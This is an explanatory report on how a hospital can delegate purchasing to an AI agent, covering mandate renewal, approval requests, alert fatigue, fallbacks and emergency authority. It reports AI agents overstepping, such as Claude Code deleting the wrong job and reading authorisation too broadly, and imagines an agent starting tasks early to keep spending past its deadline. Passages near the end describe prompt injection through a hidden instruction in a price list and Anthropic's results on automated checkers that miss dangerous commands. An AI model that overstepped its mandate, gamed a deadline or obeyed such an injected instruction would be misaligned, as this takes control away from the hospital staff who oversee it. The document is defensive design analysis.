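Stock managers have long used a formula of the same form to decide how much to order at a time.

As an illustration, let a renewal cost £60, a stale mandate waste £30 a day, and changes arrive once every 100 days on average, so that *λ* is 0.01. The best interval is then about √400, or 20 days. The full formula gives these daily costs:

| Days between renewals | Cost of renewing | Cost of staleness | Total |
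|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | £8.57 | £1.03 | £9.60 |
| 20 | £3.00 | £2.81 | £5.81 |
| 30 | £2.00 | £4.08 | £6.08 |
| 90 | £0.67 | £10.22 | £10.89 |
| 180 | £0.33 | £16.09 | £16.42 |

On these figures, the hospital's 90-day term costs nearly twice as much as a 20-day one. Renewing monthly costs only about 27p a day more than the best interval, so the hospital could choose whichever is easier to remember. The inputs are invented, but the hospital could replace them with its own. It could count how often products, suppliers or wards' needs changed last year, and estimate what it spent on goods that nobody wanted. The estimate of *h* can be fairly rough, because the formula takes a square root and a value four times too high only halves the interval.

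The formula leaves out the cost of a lapse, which mattered most in open banking. If one renewal in ten is late and each lapse costs £600 in emergency purchases, the average cost of a renewal rises by £60 and the best interval lengthens to about 28 days. The formula also assumes that changes are discovered only at scheduled renewals. If recall notices and ward closures automatically suspended the relevant part of the mandate, catching three-quarters of the changes, *λ* would fall to 0.0025 and the best interval would double from 20 days to 40.

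The assumption that a reviewer catches every change is more doubtful. With renewals every 20 days, a change goes unnoticed for about 10 days on average. If reviewers miss half of the changes each time, the average rises to about 30 days. Under the formula, the hospital would then renew more often, but this might make reviewers even less attentive, so it would be better to improve the review. The average harm of £30 a day also doesn't capture the risk of a rare disaster. If a stale mandate could lead the agent to buy a contaminated drug, the hospital should keep the drug out of the scope or stop orders as soon as a warning arrives, whatever the renewal date.

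### When the time runs out in mid-task

Suppose at midnight on day 90 the agent has ordered 200 wound drainage bottles but not the tubing that connects them to patients. If its account stops working then, the hospital will receive bottles it can't use. The agent could instead finish the job by ordering the tubing, hand it over to a member of staff, or undo it by cancelling the bottles.

The best choice depends partly on why the mandate ended. If only the date has passed, there is little reason to distrust an order the agent would have placed an hour earlier, and finishing is usually easiest. If the mandate ended because the manufacturer recalled the bottles, the agent shouldn't buy tubing for them. If it ended because the supplier changed the agent's model, a person should take over, since the new version may misread the old one's unfinished work. Undoing an order makes sense when the supplier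 will cancel it without charge and the hospital no longer needs the goods. But an agent whose account is locked has no authority to cancel, since cancelling is also an action.

Other fields rarely end authority all at once. A void time applies to take-off, so a pilot who leaves on time may complete the flight. A Lloyd's coverholder normally services its existing policies after the binder ends, and a nuclear operator that misses a repair deadline has hours to shut the plant down in an orderly way. When the EU lengthened its period for bank data, the EBA let 90-day periods already running finish, because asking customers who had just renewed to authenticate again might have confused them and accidentally cut off their apps. That was reasonable because the rule was being loosened, but if the hospital shortens its mandate because it has found a problem, it should apply the new date at once.

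The hospital could set a last starting time as well as an end date. If its longest orders take five days to arrange, the agent would not start one after day 85. For a week after day 90, the purchasing system could accept only cancellations, confirmations of delivery and the orders needed to finish tasks already under way from the agent. A system that uses credentials lasting only minutes, instead of revoking them, would have to issue the agent narrower ones during that week.

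An agent that aims to keep the shelves full might start many tasks on day 85 so that it can keep ordering after day 90. The purchasing system should therefore fix the list of unfinished tasks, and the price of each, at midnight on day 90, and count whatever the agent spends on them towards the £20,000.

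## Deciding when the agent must stop and ask

The hospital's mandate requires its purchasing agent to ask only before substituting one product for another. The hospital could add questions about other events, such as sudden price rises, and DRCF calls for clear thresholds for when an AI agent must seek human approval. But every question takes some of a busy person's attention. Before adding one, the hospital should work out who could tell if the agent failed to ask when it should have, and how carefully people are likely to answer.

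### What sets off a question

A numerical threshold is the easiest trigger to enforce. The hospital could require the agent to ask when a price is more than 10% above the last one paid, or when the month's spending passes £16,000. The purchasing system holds both figures, so it can stop the order and send the question even if the agent doesn't notice. But such thresholds only roughly track what the hospital cares about. The 10% rule would trigger a needless question about a 12% rise on a 50p item, yet miss a 9% rise on every item in the catalogue.

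The agent should also ask when conditions differ from those the hospital had in mind when it approved the mandate. As with authority that ends automatically, this works only if somebody supplies the facts. The purchasing system will have no record that a ward has started treating burns patients, who need different dressings, unless the ward manager reports it.

Some problems don't cross any threshold or breach any condition. If a ward that normally orders 40 boxes of gloves asks for 4, someone may have left off a zero, and only the agent can raise the doubt before the order goes out. No verifier can confirm at that moment that the agent should have asked, so the hospital can only test it beforehand with ambiguous requests or review a sample of the orders it placed without asking.

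Agents don't always stop when they should. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent, to "cancel my job". Several jobs were running, and the agent picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. An AI agent can't lose a binder for keeping quiet, as a Lloyd's coverholder can, so the hospital shouldn't rely only on the agent to stop when it is unsure if a mistake would do serious harm.

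### What a request should contain

A message that reads "Approve substitute product? Yes/No" forces the head of procurement either to investigate or to guess. A more useful request, sent on a Tuesday, might read:

> The agent proposes to order 40 boxes of Brand B nitrile gloves for Ward 6 for £248. The usual brand costs £232 and is out of stock until the 14th. Both are latex-free. The agent is asking because the mandate requires a decision before any substitution. Ward 6 has enough gloves to last until Friday evening, and delivery takes a day, so the order must go out by 4 p.m. on Thursday. If nobody answers, the agent will order nothing and the ward will run out on Friday.

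The agent's request for approval names the exact action because a vague approval can later seem to cover more than the user meant. Claude Code has an automated checker that decides whether a user has authorised an action. Anthropic found that when the checker let a dangerous action through, it had usually identified the danger but interpreted the user's words too broadly. In one case, the user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) but had not mentioned overwriting the project's history.

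The head of procurement can see from the agent's reason for asking that the judgement needed is about the glove and not the price. The deadline and the default show the consequences of a delay. What the agent should do after the deadline is a separate decision, but whoever answers needs to know it.

As with renewal, the facts shouldn't all come from the agent. Claude Code's checker sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. The hospital's purchasing system could fill in the price, stock level and material from its own records, and show the agent's argument separately.

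### A notice with nothing to decide

From 2018, an EU rule required investment managers to tell clients when their portfolio had fallen by 10% since the start of the reporting period, and again at each further 10%. The notice had to go out by the end of the working day, according to William-Smith (2022), in *Portfolio 10% drop rule from Mifid II to be scrapped*. A client whose £100,000 fell to £79,000 in one quarter would receive two notices. The manager did not have to stop or ask for instructions, and the client, having already delegated the investment decisions, could do little except worry or take their money out.

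When markets fell in March 2020, the UK's regulator, the FCA, relaxed the rule. Its *10% depreciation notifications* let a firm send a retail client only one notice per reporting period, provided it also directed the client to general market updates, which were meant to encourage considered rather than impulsive decisions. HM Treasury's *The Markets in Financial Instruments (Investor Reporting) (Amendment) Regulations 2022* (2022) abolished the rule for most firms from January 2023. The remaining version, for some smaller advisers, ended in October 2025. The FCA's *The MiFID Organisational Regulation* (2025) gives the aim as reducing the burden on firms while keeping appropriate protection.

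The evidence behind the decision was thin. King reports in *Government looks to abolish 10% drop notification* that professional clients had told the government repeated notices were not useful. Advisers complained to Financial Planning Today and others that the notices created needless work and unsettled investors. An executive at the investment firm Quilter argued in Portfolio Adviser that anyone who sold on receiving a notice in 2020 would have missed the recovery, but this was a hypothetical argument rather than a count of clients who sold. HM Treasury made no full impact assessment because it expected no significant impact.

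Still, the rule had two faults that the hospital could easily copy. First, an alert that spending has reached £16,000 achieves little unless it offers a choice, such as pausing non-urgent orders or raising the cap. Second, a fall in the market triggers everyone's notices on the same day. A national shortage of gloves would likewise leave procurement with many questions to answer when it was busiest.

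### Drug alerts that doctors override

Hospitals have long used software that interrupts people with questions. When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, the system may warn of an allergy, a clash with another drug or a dose too high for weak kidneys. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the research in 2006 and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts.

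Doctors may override alerts because the alerts are wrong, so a high override rate doesn't prove that doctors are careless. Karen Nanji and colleagues tested this in 2014 by having reviewers judge a sample of overrides by American outpatient clinicians. The clinicians had overridden allergy alerts and alerts about kidney function at nearly the same rate, about 77% and 78%, even though the reviewers considered 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney ones.

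Volume seems to be part of the reason. In a 2017 study of 112 primary care clinicians, Jessica Ancker and colleagues reported that the likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same consultation. Sorting alerts by severity may also help. Marilyn Paterno and colleagues compared two American hospitals in 2009. Doctors accepted 29% of moderately serious drug-interaction alerts at the hospital that sorted them, and 10% at the one that displayed them alike. For the most serious interactions, the first hospital's software blocked the prescription, so compliance was 100%, against 34% at the other. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, since nobody assigned the designs at random.

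Refusing an action outright can also cause harm. In a randomised trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues tested an almost impossible-to-override block on prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with a particular antibiotic. After a block, 57% of prescribers gave up the combination, compared with 14% in the control group. But the researchers stopped the trial early because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed.

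### Citigroup: 711 warnings in one box

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for value, creating an order worth $444 billion across 349 stocks.

The software responded with 711 messages in one pop-up box, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader could cancel everything or override all the soft blocks at once, and overrode them. Hard blocks on individual stocks stopped $248 billion of the order. No hard block applied to the basket as a whole, although Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013. The remaining $196 billion went to the bank's trading system, where further controls suspended most of it. By the time the trader cancelled the order, 14 minutes after placing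 it, the bank had sold $1.4 billion of shares and several European indices had briefly dropped. Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million, and the PRA fined it a further £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024).

The number of warnings was only part of the problem. The trader did check the size of the order, but a data feed was down, so the software multiplied the units by −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale. The one warning about the basket's total was that the total could not be found. A final box then displayed the correct figure of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK. A separate risk system eventually revealed the error by showing the desk's position moving the wrong way.

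Colleagues who might have caught the error were no quicker. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it escalated none of the 284 alerts about oversized orders. Another team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

At the hospital, one question about a £19,000 basket would be better than 60 about its contents. The question would be more useful if it included a figure from another source, such as the ward's spending last month. It would also help to have a hard block on any basket far larger than any the hospital had ever bought.

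### How long people need to take over

Automated driving offers the most precise measurements of how quickly a person can respond to a request. In 2019 Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies of drivers resuming control, many of them in simulators. The overall average was about 2.7 seconds, but averages for different groups and conditions ranged from under 1 second to nearly 20. Drivers took longer if they had been doing something else, especially if they were holding a device. In a 2017 experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers who took over without urgency needed between 2 and 26 seconds.

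People can respond quickly to a handover but make poor decisions. Christian Gold and colleagues found in 2013 that drivers with 5 seconds' warning acted sooner than those with 7, but made worse decisions and checked their mirrors less. In a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds after the handover before their steering settled. Their steering was steadier at first when handovers came at regular intervals than when the system handed back control because they had looked away from the road.

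Those timings don't apply to purchasing, where a decision can usually wait for hours, but the gap between responding and understanding still does. The head of procurement can press "approve" within two seconds of opening a message but may need ten minutes to find out whether a glove is suitable, so the deadline should allow time for that check. The finding about regular handovers also suggests collecting non-urgent questions and sending them at fixed times, such as 11 a.m. and 3 p.m.

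### How people supervise AI agents

Most of the published figures on people supervising AI agents come from Anthropic and concern programmers using Claude Code. By default, the agent used to ask for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests, up from 93% in the company's earlier account. As with drug alerts, the rate doesn't show whether users were reading the requests, since most of the commands were probably harmless.

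Anthropic therefore ran an experiment. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were joining a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's automated checker, an AI model, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

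The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the checker let through, so using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Adding people as a second check gains almost nothing if they are clicking through everything.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer with a live database. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic also used the results to justify replacing manual approval with the checker as the default in its own product. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant confirmation wears people out, but points out that the checker still missed 11% of the commands. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had overstepped. Anthropic concedes that relying on that version was arguably a step backwards for someone who does review each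 action carefully.

Claude Code can ask users to approve a plan for the whole task before it starts. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests to approve individual actions. The higher rate suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous actions they caught, since they may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach.

Oversight also changes with experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had passed 40%. Interruptions rose over the same range, from 5% of the agent's turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in, although experienced users may also be attempting harder tasks. A hospital can't rely on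 the same shift, because its head of procurement delegates purchasing so as not to watch it, whereas a programmer is often at the screen while Claude Code works.

Claude Code also stops on its own to ask the user questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupt it. It was offering a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and seeking approval for an action in only 11%. These figures rely on Claude to classify the behavior of its own company's product, and they don't count the occasions when the agent should have asked but went ahead. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

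### Reviewing every order or the riskiest tenth

Suppose a group of hospitals has agents that place 200 orders a day, of which 4 are wrong. A tired reviewer who looks at all 200 and catches 30% of the errors finds 1.2 a day. Now suppose software ranks the orders by risk, and the riskiest 20 contain 80% of the errors, or 3.2 a day. A reviewer who has time to examine those 20 properly and catches 75% of their errors finds 2.4 a day, twice as many as before, while reviewing a tenth of the orders.

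The result depends on the quality of the ranking. With a 75% catch rate, the numbers are:

| Share of all errors in the riskiest 20 orders | Errors among those 20 | Errors found a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (no better than chance) | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 25% | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 60% | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 100% | 4.0 | 3.0 |

Reviewing only the riskiest tenth of an agent's actions catches more errors than reviewing all of them only if that tenth contains more than 40% of the errors. This threshold assumes that a careful reviewer catches 75% of the errors they check, while a reviewer tired from checking everything catches 30% (30/75 = 40%).

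The catch rates are invented, but there is some reason to expect them to differ. In the full set, 1 order in 50 is wrong, compared with about 1 in 6 of the riskiest 20, and people are worse at spotting things they rarely see. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, which used a search task resembling baggage screening, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1 image in 100 did. If the hospital group's reviewers did equally well, catching 70% of errors in the full set and 93% in the riskiest 20, the ranking would need to put 75% of the errors in those 20 to be worth using.

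If reviewers caught errors at rates like those in Anthropic's experiment, 5% after seeing too many requests and 17% when fresh, the ranking would need to capture only 29% of the errors for a fresh reviewer to find as many as an overloaded one checking every order. But even if the ranking captured 80%, the fresh reviewer would find only about one error every two days. Choosing the right orders helps little if the reviewer can't tell from the request what is wrong.

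The ranking shouldn't depend mainly on the agent's confidence, because that would put its confident mistakes at the bottom. Records of unusual quantities, new products and changed prices are a safer basis. The group can also test the ranking by having someone carefully review a random 10 of the other 180 orders each day. Over 90 days, a reviewer who catches 75% of errors would find about three in this sample if the ranking captures 80% of all errors, but about nine if it captures only 40%.

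### Asking often or rarely

Frequent questions make the most sense when an agent is new. Nobody yet knows which of its orders go wrong, so there is no basis for ranking them, and a person may notice a problem that no rule anticipated. Frequent review also suits work where one mistake could be disastrous and there are few enough decisions to examine properly. Anthropic makes automated checks the default but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

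For routine work, the evidence supports asking rarely. Anthropic opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action, arguing that they create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the independent research on drug alerts supports it, since doctors didn't become more careful as the alerts multiplied. A person who approves everything also makes the process look safer than it is, and may take the blame for a mistake they had little chance of catching.

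Asking rarely is safe only if another control covers the orders nobody reviews. The hospital group could use hard blocks for purchases it would never want and keep questions for those that need judgement. It could then set the thresholds to match the time available for answering. If a reviewer has an hour a day and needs three minutes per question, the thresholds should produce about 20 questions on an ordinary day. When a shortage produces 60, the orders behind the other 40 should wait, because letting them through unreviewed would remove the check on the day the agents were most likely to need it.

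## What the agent does when nobody answers

Suppose that at 6 p.m. on a Friday, a drug wholesaler, one of the hospital's 12 suppliers, runs out of its usual make of noradrenaline, which keeps up the blood pressure of very ill patients. The agent asks whether it may order another manufacturer's version. That version comes in a different strength, so a tired nurse could give the wrong dose. The head of procurement has gone home, and intensive care will use its last ampoule at 6 a.m. on Sunday.

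The mandate requires the agent to ask, but it has no fallback rule for when the agent may not continue and no decision has arrived. Leaving this rule out is still a choice, because an agent that waits indefinitely has in effect refused the order.

| Fallback | What the purchasing agent would do | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Drop the order and inform the ward | The ward has to find the drug itself, perhaps too late |
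| Hold | Keep the order ready and go on asking | The shelf empties while the question waits |
| Carry on within narrower bounds | Order two days' supply of a version the pharmacy approved in advance | The approved version may no longer be suitable |
| Move to a safe state | Stop ordering the drug and hand the shortage to the on-call pharmacist | The pharmacist may not answer either |

Engineers face the same choice with door locks. A bank vault should stay shut when the power fails, but the magnetic lock on a fire exit should release, because trapping people is worse than letting in a burglar. The hospital likewise needs different fallbacks for different goods. The agent can hold an order for printer paper and should refuse an order with a firm that isn't on the list, but holding or refusing an order for noradrenaline could kill someone.

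### Ten seconds, then a controlled stop

Regulators have specified a fallback for automated cars down to the second. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that drive a car in its lane on motorway-like roads, at up to 130 km/h in the current version, while the driver does something else. When the system can't continue, it goes through these steps:

1. It issues a "transition demand", a request for the driver to take over. For roadworks or sudden bad weather, it does so on detection. For an event it knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must ask early enough that the car could stop before the exit if the driver never responded.
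2. The demand combines a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and cuts off any film playing on the dashboard. Within four seconds the warning must intensify and include something the driver can feel. The car keeps driving meanwhile. It may slow down, but it normally may not stop.
3. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the system starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began. It may start at once after a severe failure.
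4. The car switches on its hazard lights and brakes, normally at no more than 4 m/s². It stops wherever the risk is lowest in the circumstances, which may be the hard shoulder or its own lane. The driver can still take over.
5. Once the car has stopped, the system switches off. The car won't move again without manual input, and the driver can't reactivate the system until the next engine start.

At 130 km/h, a car covers about 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 metres braking at 4 m/s². The system must therefore ask at least about 520 metres before a planned exit. The hospital can work backwards in the same way. If the wholesaler needs 12 hours to deliver noradrenaline, the fallback has to begin by 6 p.m. on Saturday. The agent could ask the head of procurement on Friday evening and, if there is no reply by 9 a.m. on Saturday, phone the on-call pharmacist, who would have nine hours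 to decide.

A car that stops in a live motorway lane is a hazard, so the regulation allows speeds above 60 km/h only if the system can change lanes during the manoeuvre. A hospital could likewise require a better fallback before giving its agent more authority, for example by letting it order critical drugs only in weeks when the pharmacy has someone on call.

The ten-second wait appears to have survived the later amendments. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a running list of changes to the regulation, summarises four supplements on matters such as lane changes and electromagnetic interference. Another proposal, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), removes lane-keeping systems from Regulation 157 if they are approved under the UN's new rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported the adoption of those rules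 in June.

The new rules also cover cars with nobody on board to take over. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, a car must move to a "mitigated risk condition" if its user fails to respond. Draft guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, leaves open how the car does this. It might stop in its lane or on the shoulder, leave the highway, or drive to the nearest parking space. "Mitigated" is more accurate than "minimum", since the best available stop may still be dangerous.

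### A drone that loses its radio link

A drone that has lost its control link can't receive instructions, so its operator has to choose its response before take-off. Consumer drones can commonly be set to hover, land where they are, or climb to a set height and fly straight back to their starting point. Landing is a poor choice over a lake, and a drone set to return at 40 metres may hit a 60-metre crane.

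Larger unmanned aircraft that lose contact with their crew usually fly a planned route to a place where they can circle while the crew tries to restore it. In the United States, the aircraft's transponder can broadcast the code 7400 to signal to air traffic controllers that the link is down. Controllers who already have the route can then keep other aircraft away from it. The hospital's wards would benefit from similar notice, because a ward that knows the agent will order nothing when its question goes unanswered can start phoning other hospitals.

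Operators also have to test the fallback. In August 2010, a US Navy helicopter drone called Fire Scout lost contact with its operators during a test flight in Maryland. A software fault stopped it from following its programmed procedure for that situation, and it flew about 23 miles, into restricted airspace near Washington, before they regained control. The hospital could test its fallback by sending a question on a quiet Saturday after telling everyone not to answer.

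### Cruise: pulling over with a person under the car

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her at 18.6 mph and ran over her.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened after the impact, using the reports of an investigation that Cruise commissioned. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later it started moving again, to pull over and reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. It dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. Remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already moving. It stopped only because its software detected a wheel slipping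 against her legs, and might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

Exponent, an engineering consultancy, traced the pull-over to three errors, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The system failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and got the car's own position wrong. It classified the collision as a side impact. Clearing the lane might have been sensible after a light knock on the side, but it was terrible with somebody under the car.

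Koopman argues that the car should at least have waited for the remote staff before it moved. It had braked for an object that its software presumed might be a person, and Exponent conceded that an alert human driver would have investigated before driving on. Koopman suggests that Cruise might have designed the car to clear the road quickly because its cars had drawn heavy criticism for repeatedly stopping in traffic and obstructing emergency crews. A stranded car can delay an ambulance, but a car that waits for half a minute can still pull over afterwards, while nobody can undo the dragging.

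The hospital's agent could make a similar mistake if its connection fails just as it submits the noradrenaline order and it can't determine whether the order went through. A fallback of "cancel everything and start again" might cancel a delivery already on its way. It would be safer to leave that order alone, place no new ones and phone the wholesaler.

### What Cruise told the regulators

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise (2024) published a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on what they did with that information. Staff who briefed officials that day played, or tried to play, a full video and let it "speak for itself". They did not point out the dragging to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) or to NHTSA, the federal regulator, and poor internet connections probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing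 it clearly. Journalists saw a version that ended before the Cruise car hit her. Cruise's one-day and ten-day written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging, according to Koopman.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permit to operate driverless cars in California, accusing the company of failing to disclose the manoeuvre. The DMV claimed it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company cut 24% of its workforce.

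Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no proof that staff had set out to mislead anyone. The firm had not interviewed the regulators. Smith (2024) points out that its clients included Cruise and GM, and that its report contains nothing on GM's internal discussions. The finding looks weaker since November 2024, when Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation and agreed to pay $500,000. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month.

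Whoever reviews a fallback needs to learn its worst result first. If intensive care runs out of noradrenaline on Sunday, Monday's report to the head of procurement should begin with that rather than leave it in the log.

### Breaking a rule and answering for it

A fallback normally keeps the delegate within its authority, but US aviation law lets pilots break flight rules in an emergency that requires immediate action. Under 14 CFR 91.3 (eCFR, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*), a pilot may deviate only as far as the emergency requires, and the regulator can then demand a written report. A pilot who departs from a controller's clearance must also notify air traffic control as soon as possible and get a new clearance, according to the FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015).

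A pilot with smoke in the cabin can turn towards the nearest airport without waiting for permission, but can't use the smoke to justify skipping the landing queue at the original destination.

eCFR's *In-flight emergency* gives the same power to remote pilots of small drones, who are safely on the ground, so shared danger doesn't explain this trust in pilots. Unlike an AI agent, both kinds of pilot have a certificate they can lose if they can't justify what they did.

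### Überlingen: two instructions, seven seconds apart

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL Boeing cargo plane were on course to collide at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A Swiss controller, who was handling two workstations alone, noticed late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later the Tupolev's collision-avoidance system, TCAS, instructed them to climb. The two aircraft's TCAS units had coordinated, so the Boeing's crew were instructed to descend, and they did. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller's instruction and also descended. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

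German investigators found that the controller had noticed the danger too late and that the Tupolev's crew had continued to descend against TCAS. They also criticised the rules as incomplete and partly contradictory about which instruction took priority. The Tupolev's manual treated air traffic control as the main safeguard and TCAS as a backup. A near-collision between two Japan Airlines jets in January 2001 had already shown the danger of following a controller's instruction against TCAS. One captain had done so, and about 100 people were injured in the violent manoeuvre that followed.

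In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, stated explicitly that pilots must follow TCAS even if a controller disagrees, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports that it is following TCAS, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the conflict is over.

Either source would probably have saved the aircraft if both crews had followed it, since the controller had left the Boeing level. TCAS had the advantage of fresher data and gave the two crews compatible instructions. The hospital will have conflicts too, such as when a ward manager urgently wants a dressing that the infection control team has suspended. The mandate should state whose instruction takes priority, and both teams should know. If the mandate doesn't settle a conflict, the agent could place no order and ask both teams together.

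### Whether an agent should ever exceed its mandate

Suppose nobody answers by 6 p.m. on Saturday, and the only noradrenaline available costs £2,600, which is over the agent's £2,000 cap. A human buyer who let a patient die to stay within that limit would get little sympathy. A delegate that never departs from its instructions will occasionally cause a disaster by following them.

English law sometimes lets a person act for an owner without instructions, under a doctrine called agency of necessity. In *Great Northern Railway v Swaffield* (1874), nobody collected a horse from a station, so the railway put it in a stable. The court made the owner pay the bill, though he had never agreed to it. The doctrine applies only if the person acting had no practical way to get instructions in time, and acted reasonably and in good faith for the owner's benefit. In *Springer v Great Western Railway* (1921),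 a railway sold a delayed cargo of tomatoes because they were going bad. It had to compensate the owner because it could have contacted him first. In *Prager v Blatspiel* (1924), an agent who couldn't reach a buyer in occupied Romania sold the buyer's furs. The court found that the sale was unnecessary, because the furs could have been stored, and that the agent hadn't acted in good faith.

An AI agent would have to judge for itself whether those conditions were met, when it had the least information, and it could easily be wrong. An emergency exception would also make it obvious to attackers what to claim. A fraudulent supplier could write that a patient will die unless the agent pays within ten minutes. If thousands of hospitals use the same model, one message that fools it could work on all of them, whereas human buyers would make different mistakes from one another.

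The published rules of the two largest American AI developers mostly reject an exception. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks them not to take high-stakes actions that the people they work for have prohibited, or would prohibit if asked. It would rather a model raise concerns or decline to continue than take drastic action alone. Anthropic admits that this rules out going against human oversight even where doing so would be good, but accepts this because nobody can yet verify a model's motives and judgement well enough. It also recognises that waiting has serious drawbacks, so it wants Claude to find ways to ask a human questions, keep its choices reversible and continue with other work in the meantime. In one narrow exception that resembles emergency authority, Claude should always direct users to emergency services when life is at risk,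 whatever the business deploying it has instructed.

In 2025 editions of its Model Spec, OpenAI treated reducing harm as a limit on how a model pursues its task, and told models not to act on their own initiative to prevent harm to third parties. The October 2026 revision leaves more to a model's judgement where instructions run out, but it makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation and keeps that judgement within firm boundaries and human oversight. This helps more with gaps in a mandate than with clear limits such as a £2,000 cap, where the agent still has an instruction to follow.

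The case against an open-ended exception is stronger for now, mainly because the hospital can get most of the benefit by writing down the emergency powers beforehand. If a drug on a short critical list will run out within 12 hours and two named people have not answered, the agent could be allowed to order 48 hours' supply of a version the pharmacy has already approved. The order would have to come from a listed supplier and cost no more than £3,000, and the agent could not place another until a person had reviewed the first. The stock figure should come from the pharmacy's own system.

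That order would be within the mandate, and the purchasing system could check every condition except whether the pharmacy's advance approval still made sense. In emergencies that nobody listed, the agent can ring the ward, the on-call manager and the switchboard. These calls cost almost nothing and require no authority to spend money. Sometimes nobody will answer, and the agent will have to let a preventable harm happen. A hospital that finds this unacceptable for a particular drug should keep a person responsible for ordering it.

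## Putting the mandate into a form that software can check

The hospital's purchasing system can refuse a £2,100 order only if it holds the mandate in a form it can compare with the order. A supplier that takes orders on its own website has a harder job, because it has never seen the hospital's rules and can't tell whether the hospital wrote the ones the agent presents.

### Why the check sits outside the model

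Suppose a price list contains a hidden instruction for the agent to order 500 boxes of masks, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection. The model could ignore a £2,000 limit in its prompt, because it receives both the limit and the attacker's instruction as text. A verifier enforces the limit without reading the price list. It rejects any order totalling more than £2,000, regardless of why the agent placed it.

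AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol that Google announced in September 2025, assumes that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection. Its security rules therefore treat every agent, including the user's own, as a potential attacker. Like AP2, *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) starts from a design in which the model proposes an action and other software decides whether to authorise it.

The agent must also have no way to bypass the verifier, such as a card number that it can use on any website. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a design in which the agent can only request an operation, such as a payment. A custodian holds the credentials, checks each request against what the user approved and carries out the operation.

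The constraints limit how much a bad choice can cost, but they don't make the agent choose well. If the price list leads the agent to buy the worst glove on the approved list, the order still passes the verifier's checks.

### Signatures, tokens and capabilities

A digital signature uses two linked keys. The hospital signs the mandate with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the hospital signed exactly that text. If somebody changes £2,000 to £20,000, the check fails. The signature doesn't show that the terms are sensible or that the hospital still wants them.

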